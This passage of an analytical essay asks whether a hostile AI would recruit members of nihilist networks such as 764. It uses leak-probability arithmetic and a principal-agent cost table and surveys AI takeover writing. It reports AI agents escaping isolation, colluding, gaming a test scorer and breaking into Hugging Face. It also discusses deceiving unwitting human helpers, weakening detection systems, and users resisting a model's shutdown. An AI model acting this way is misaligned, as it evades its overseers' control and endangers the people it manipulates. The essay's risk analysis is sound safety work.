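The figures for recent recruits are also skewed towards short careers. Anyone who joined in 2025 and has already been arrested must have had a short career, and the people who joined that year and will last until 2029 aren't in the figures yet. Nixon may still be right, but to check we would need to know what share of each year's recruits police had arrested within, say, 18 months of joining.

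The groups outlast their leaders. In the leaked chats, Nepal names the people he plans to hand 764 over to. Other members leave and start their own versions. *1378, Part 1*, by bxwrites, attributes these splits to a wish for notoriety and describes the splinter groups as the same core of abusers committing the same crimes. A new name can confuse the police for a while, but members seem to choose one mainly to become famous under it.

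This resilience would be of limited use to a client with a secret plan. 764 has repeatedly survived exposure by replacing the members it lost, but new members wouldn't make the plan secret again once the police had read it.

### Efficiency, security and a worked example

Researchers who study covert networks describe a trade-off between efficiency and security. People who plan something together can work faster if they all talk to each other, but then each can identify all the others.

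Suppose a group has ten members. If they all know each other, a message reaches anyone in one step, but a single informer can name the other nine. If they form a chain, in which each person knows only his neighbors, nobody can name more than two people. But a message may need nine steps to get from one end to the other, and one arrest in the middle cuts the chain in two. If one person at the center deals with each of the others separately, no message needs more than two steps, and the other nine can name only the person at the center, who can name everybody.

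764's leaders have tried to improve security by dividing members into cells and ranks. But a member gains clout only among people who know what he did, so he has a reason to reveal it. The leaked chats also show several people active in more than one cell, so a breach in one could expose another.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know about a plan as well as on the links between them. Suppose each person who knows has a 5 percent chance per month of exposing the plan by boasting, quarreling or informing. One person then has about a 74 percent chance (0.95⁶) of keeping the secret for six months, while a group of ten has about a 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰). Over a single week, the same group has about an 89 percent chance. Leaks are therefore a serious obstacle to a long plan but only a small one to an attack carried out within days of being conceived.

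This calculation assumes that each member's risk is independent of the others', which is unrealistic in several ways:

- Members may share the same danger. If the whole 5 percent risk came from an informer in the one chat they all used, the ten would do as well as one person, at 74 percent.
- Members provoke each other. Ten people form 45 pairs. If each pair also has a 1 percent chance each month of a quarrel that exposes the plan, the group's chance of keeping the secret for six months falls from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent.
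- Some groups are more careful than others. If members have a monthly risk of 1 percent in half of the groups and 9 percent in the rest, the average is still 5 percent, but more than a quarter of the groups keep their secret. Almost all of these are the careful ones.

Differences like these may help explain how a few people last for years in a network that leaks so much. The calculation also treats exposure as the end of the plan, but Nepal's chats show that a plan may survive exposure if nobody who reads the messages can or will act.

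### An AI that keeps its recruits apart

An AI could deal with each recruit separately, so that recruits never met and couldn't quarrel with or name each other. The person at the center of such an arrangement is normally its weak point, but police can't arrest an AI or offer it a shorter sentence for cooperating.

Separating people limits what each can reveal but doesn't by itself make them more discreet, so how much it would help depends on the task. If ten people did ten unrelated jobs, each job would have a 74 percent chance of staying secret for six months, and we should expect about seven of them to do so. If the plan failed as soon as anyone talked about it, the chance of it staying secret that long would still be about 5 percent.

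Recruitment by a hostile AI might make members of the Com less discreet. A recruit with no other people in the plot to impress has a reason to look for an audience outside it. Even if the AI invented admirers for him, he would probably still want to impress people he already knew.

Isolation would also make recruits harder to vet. 764's leaders could watch a newcomer for a year and compare impressions of him, but an AI that approached strangers one at a time would know little about them beyond what they told it. If one account in 50 in these spaces belonged to a police officer, researcher or journalist (an invented figure), an AI that approached 50 accounts would have a 64 percent chance of contacting at least one. The AI might be better than people at spotting impostors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

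Finally, conversations with an AI leave logs, and even if the AI erased its own copy, another might remain on the recruit's phone. CyberScoop reported that, according to prosecutors, Alexis Chavez came out of his back door and threw his phone over a neighbor's fence when the FBI searched his home in July 2024. The AI couldn't count on a recruit to erase his copy in time, particularly in a network whose members save such material to trade and show off. If one recruit went to the police, officers could read the AI's messages and search for similar ones sent to other people, though they might not realize that an AI had written them.

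## Whether a hostile AI would want such recruits

Premise 4 also depends on how useful these recruits would be to a hostile AI, which depends on what the AI would lack and who else could supply it. AI safety writers have discussed human helpers at some length, but they usually have very different people in mind.

### Human helpers in AI safety writing

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagines AI systems that are each about as capable as a skilled person. He estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would provide plenty of labor, but they would need servers that people couldn't switch off. Karnofsky suggests that they might use deception, threats or promises to get human allies to rent servers and buy property. The authorities might not notice, because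 the property would officially belong to a person. This work requires someone a landlord and a bank will trust, which rules out much of the Com.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a more patient strategy. In its scenario, an AI depends on one large data center and can't copy itself elsewhere, so it probably wouldn't survive being caught trying to seize power. Instead, it builds public support until switching it off would be unpopular. It gives believers a quasi-religious message, talks to more skeptical people about economic renewal, and tells the powerful that they can't win and may as well join. The author guesses that 25 to 30 percent of the public take up fanatical beliefs easily, but offers no data.

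Even so, the AI in this story doesn't rely on fanatics, because opponents could discredit a movement that had no other members. Open support from 764 would do the AI's movement more harm than good. The author is very uncertain about the scenario, which requires a long period in which AI can sway the public but can't take physical control. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* goes further and argues that an AI might gain more by openly promoting its values than by gambling on total control. Such an AI would have less to hide but would depend even more on its reputation.

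The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* backs several ambitious people and gives more help to those who make progress. The essay suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets. A commenter imagines a smaller scheme in which a likeable AI brings together a few talented people who have grown attached to it. They improve its abilities, win over a politician or discredit its critics.

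The commenter's group might attract people who are dissatisfied with the status quo, the closest this discussion comes to the people in premise 1. But its members need professional skills and must cooperate for a long time. The commenter also observes that the young professionals who would be most useful seem surprisingly resistant to falling for a chatbot.

Other writers think an AI could recruit much more widely. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a rogue superintelligence could start its own cult or religion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a powerful AI could persuade most people of something slightly crazy, such as that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining them. Recent experiments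 make this more believable. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes four, with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive in text than expert humans, even those who had practiced and stood to win £1,000. If an AI can persuade ordinary people, it has less reason to look for people who hate society.

In AI safety writing, people who want destruction usually choose the aim and the AI carries it out. The "Genocidal Humans" section of Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* is about people who might build a dangerous AI, or instruct one, to destroy humanity. *USD500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* mentions nihilists among the small groups that might use AI to kill everyone else. The UK government's 2023 paper *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* identified manipulating people as one of the most immediate ways an AI could gain influence. According to Gizmodo, the paper also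 considered terrorists who might give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

Forum writers have occasionally imagined people who would knowingly help an AI because they welcomed the catastrophe, but none of the works named here suggests that an AI would prefer such recruits. This is weak evidence against premise 4, since few of these writers seem to have had 764 in mind. The tasks they describe are better evidence, because renting property, influencing politicians and building a movement are all jobs for people others trust.

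### Recruitment as a principal-agent problem

Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ from its own and whom it can't fully observe. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem. To avoid confusion with AI agents, we will call the principal the client and the agent the recruit. The client has to choose someone suitable, explain the task, check the work and keep the recruit from changing sides.

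Four kinds of recruit are worth comparing: a member of the Com, a stranger who works for pay, a user devoted to a chatbot, and an employee with access to something the AI needs.

A hostile AI could most easily assess a devoted user, who has often spent months telling the chatbot about his life. It could check a paid stranger's references or work history. An employee's job shows what he has access to, but not whether he would help or report the approach. The recorded crime that the Com requires for entry shows that a person is willing to be cruel, but it is little evidence that he is punctual or discreet.

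A hostile AI would have to tell the recruit enough to do the job, but preferably not what the job is for. The stranger expects this, since couriers rarely ask why a parcel matters. An employee may need only a small request that looks like ordinary work. A devoted user may fit the instructions into a private story and act on that. The Com member has a reason to change the task, because a more shocking version earns him more clout.

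Supervision is a problem with all four, since an AI without cameras or robots has to rely on what people tell it. A stranger can send a photograph or receipt that means nothing to anyone else. An AI that already runs on a company's computers might see the results of an employee's work directly. The Com's recordings would be evidence for the police as well as for the AI. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that AI surveillance will make subordinates easier for future dictators to control, but an AI in hiding has no police force to act on what it sees.

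Loyalty matters most when someone else makes the recruit a better offer, such as a shorter prison sentence. The stranger has no loyalty, but he knows almost nothing. The devoted user may be very loyal. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in 2025, users protested until the company brought it back. *abramdemski's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, takes this as proof that an AI can get people to resist its shutdown. Commenters replied that GPT-4o may have had no such strategy, and that some users had lost something they valued. Either way, the users were loyal to one model's personality, and another AI might not inherit that loyalty.

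The same post starts from an unverified rumor about a high-ranking person with "AI psychosis" and discusses what could happen if someone at a leading AI company became attached to a chatbot. Such a person might try to copy the model out of the company or spread its persona. An employee with both devotion and access would be far more useful to a hostile AI than a large group of teenagers with neither. The rumor is not evidence that such a person exists.

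### A worked example

We can make the comparison more precise with a simple formula. If a recruit completes a task with probability p, the task is worth B to the AI, he exposes the AI with probability q, and exposure costs it L, then:

net value = pB − qL

The table uses invented numbers. The employee's task is worth 10 units because of his access, and every other task is worth 1. The last three columns give each recruit's net value when the loss from exposure is 1, 5 or 100 units.

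| Recruit | p | q | L = 1 | L = 5 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Com member | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −19.6 |
| Paid stranger | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1.3 |
| Devoted chatbot user | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −7.5 |
| Employee with access | 0.2 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.5 | −28.0 |

With these numbers, the AI should recruit the Com member only if its loss from exposure would be less than twice the value of the task. For the paid stranger, the limit is 35 times the value of the task. If the loss would be 100 units, the AI should recruit nobody. The AI in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* reasons in roughly this way about any step that might get it shut down.

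The column for L = 1 describes an AI with little to lose, perhaps because its developer is about to replace it. It might accept almost any help, including a Com member's, particularly for a task that would take only days and end before leaks became likely. So premise 4 is more plausible for a desperate AI than for a patient one. But a desperate AI also has less time to find and win over recruits, and even then the Com member is the least valuable of the four.

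### Knowing allies and unwitting instruments

Exposure means something different for a knowing ally, who helps an AI while aware of what it is and what it wants, than for an unwitting instrument, who does the same work without that knowledge. The formula does not show this difference.

Suppose two men each carry a computer into a rented office and switch it on. Mark knows he is doing it for an AI that wants to escape its developer's control. Luke thinks he is doing a favor for a friend he met through an online game. The computers run equally well, so if nothing else happens, the AI has gained nothing from Mark knowing the truth.

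The difference matters when something goes wrong. If the building manager asks what the computer is for, Luke can repeat his friend's explanation and sound honest because he believes it, while Mark has to lie. If the police question them, Luke can give them a friend's account name, but Mark can tell them that a hostile AI exists and where it is running.

Mark has some advantages over Luke. If the office is locked, Mark can work out what the AI would want and find another way, while Luke may just go home. If the next request is obviously harmful, Luke will probably refuse. He may also discover that he was tricked, and his anger would give him a strong reason to help investigators. An AI would therefore prefer a knowing ally mainly for work that requires judgment or is obviously harmful.

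Suppose Mark is a nihilist who agrees to help because he wants society to collapse. His consent matters to a court deciding how much to blame him, but it matters to the AI only if it changes how he behaves, and that change may not be useful. When the office is locked, he will improvise something destructive, and he may damage the power supply or something else the AI needs.

Mark's consent would be more useful to an AI that wanted human extinction, but the AI would still have to find out whether he meant it, so deceiving Luke would usually be safer than trusting Mark.

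### What nihilists could offer

Such recruits could be useful because they have no moral limits on targets. A paid courier may refuse to hurt anyone, but a nihilist has no moral reason to object. This helps only if the AI wants someone hurt, and most of the tasks that Karnofsky lists for human allies are closer to renting a server.

An AI could also replace recruits it lost, since groups like 764 have replaced arrested members for years. However, it would have to select and instruct each replacement from the beginning, and every failure would give investigators another set of messages to compare.

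The best argument for premise 4 is probably that such recruits offer deniability. When someone from the Com attacks a stranger, the network's culture of cruelty gives the police an explanation, and they may not look into whether someone else commissioned the attack. They would be more likely to do so if the attacker were an accountant with no history of violence. If a boy from the Com said an AI had told him to do it, people might not believe him. Courts have rejected some members' claims that other people forced them.

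Deniability lasts only until someone reads the messages, so the recruits' main advantage depends on investigators overlooking evidence that they routinely collect.

Most members also have few skills that a capable AI lacks, and a paid stranger could supply physical presence just as well.

The last drawback is the public reaction. Security services are already thinking about AI that escapes human control. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, named "non-human, autonomous AI systems" among potential future risks. If investigators found that an AI had directed a killing, governments might restrict many other systems, and companies would search theirs for similar behavior. The AI could lose far more than it gained from one attack, so L would be large. An AI that expected its role to stay hidden, or benefited from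 public panic, might not be deterred.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got a great deal of help from other AI agents, not from people. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how it happened.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, and they weren't trying to take over anything larger.

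Some of these agents recruited others. One coordinator assigned agents to find others that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin the recruits' chances of passing. One recruit agreed and then tried to delay. After another agent told it that it had nothing left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others, it apparently went ahead.

Selection was simple because an agent could state its remaining budget. Loyalty was high, although the agents earned neither money nor rank. During the main part of the attack, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, and their written reasoning often mentioned helping their peers. OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, which may partly explain this. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity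 malicious.

The agents still had principal-agent problems. Some ignored requests to wait, one accidentally impersonated another, and several eventually began signing their messages cryptographically. But they could find a helper, brief it and get a result within hours, faster than any human recruiter in the Com could.

The recruiters looked for helpers with little to lose, but this supports premise 4 less than it might seem to. An AI that applied the same rule to people might approach those who were suicidal or expected to go to prison. Despair is much harder to verify than a budget, though, and a desperate person can still recover, confide in someone or change his mind.

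Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, which is about people who might seize power with AI, argues that plotters with enough AI systems could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. A hostile AI would have the same reason to prefer AI systems to human recruits, provided those systems would cooperate with it.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes how incidents like this could lead to a takeover. Agents would set up a hidden operation inside the AI company, draw later and more capable models into it, and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed over more and more of its work. In August 2026, Cotra thought leading models would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months.

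In Cotra's account, the AI doesn't recruit outsiders. The company's own staff unwittingly help it by continuing to do their jobs, supplying computers and training new models. They would have better access than anyone in the Com, and the AI wouldn't have to approach them. The Hugging Face attack took place entirely on computers, though, so it doesn't show whom an AI would turn to if it needed something done in the physical world.

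### A person who uses AI to recruit

Someone in the Com could use AI to find and manipulate recruits even if the AI weren't misaligned, since it would only have to follow instructions. In 2023, before he encountered a chatbot recruiter himself, Jonathan Hall warned that chatbots might "be programmed — or, even worse, decide" to spread violent extremism, according to Dupré's *UK Appointee Warns Rogue AIs Could Recruit Terrorists*. Programming a chatbot to do this requires much less than a chatbot deciding to do it, because a person supplies the motive.

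The incentives also differ, because a hostile AI has to worry about exposure, while a member of 764 gains clout when others learn what he has made people do. He already has a reputation in the network and perhaps recordings he can use for blackmail. AI would let him talk to many more people at once. He risks prison, but many members have accepted that risk without AI.

Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* covers catastrophes that people might cause with AI and leaves out takeover by the AI itself. In one scenario, better persuasion tools make it easy to recruit technically skilled people for mass killings. Martin rates the wider category, in which AI gradually makes civilization more fragile, as highly plausible but moderate or low in severity, and says the underlying scores rest on intuition. Because the scenario involves skilled recruits, even here the person in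 charge isn't mainly looking for nihilists.

Sources disagree about how dangerous a nihilist would be as the person in charge. *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety* treats terrorists, who usually want political change, as less of a worry than mass shooters and serial killers who value hurting people for its own sake. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) similarly warns against lumping such people together, since most terrorists would be unlikely to want everyone dead. A forum commenter replying to the first piece isn't worried, arguing that anyone who really wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would already have found more effective ways than a mass shooting, and that we don't see such people.

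The reply depends on killers choosing their methods well. Some may choose badly because they are young, impulsive or ignorant, and an AI could make up for that by planning for them. But many members of the Com seem to want recognition more than the largest possible number of victims, and better planning wouldn't change what they want.

Human misuse is also easier to act against, because developers can train models to refuse instructions to recruit for violence and prosecutors have someone to charge. Neither helps much against an AI that acts on its own initiative. The two could look identical from the outside, since a teenager would receive the same messages in either case. Given the incentives, investigators who found an AI recruiting in the Com should first look for the person who had set it up.
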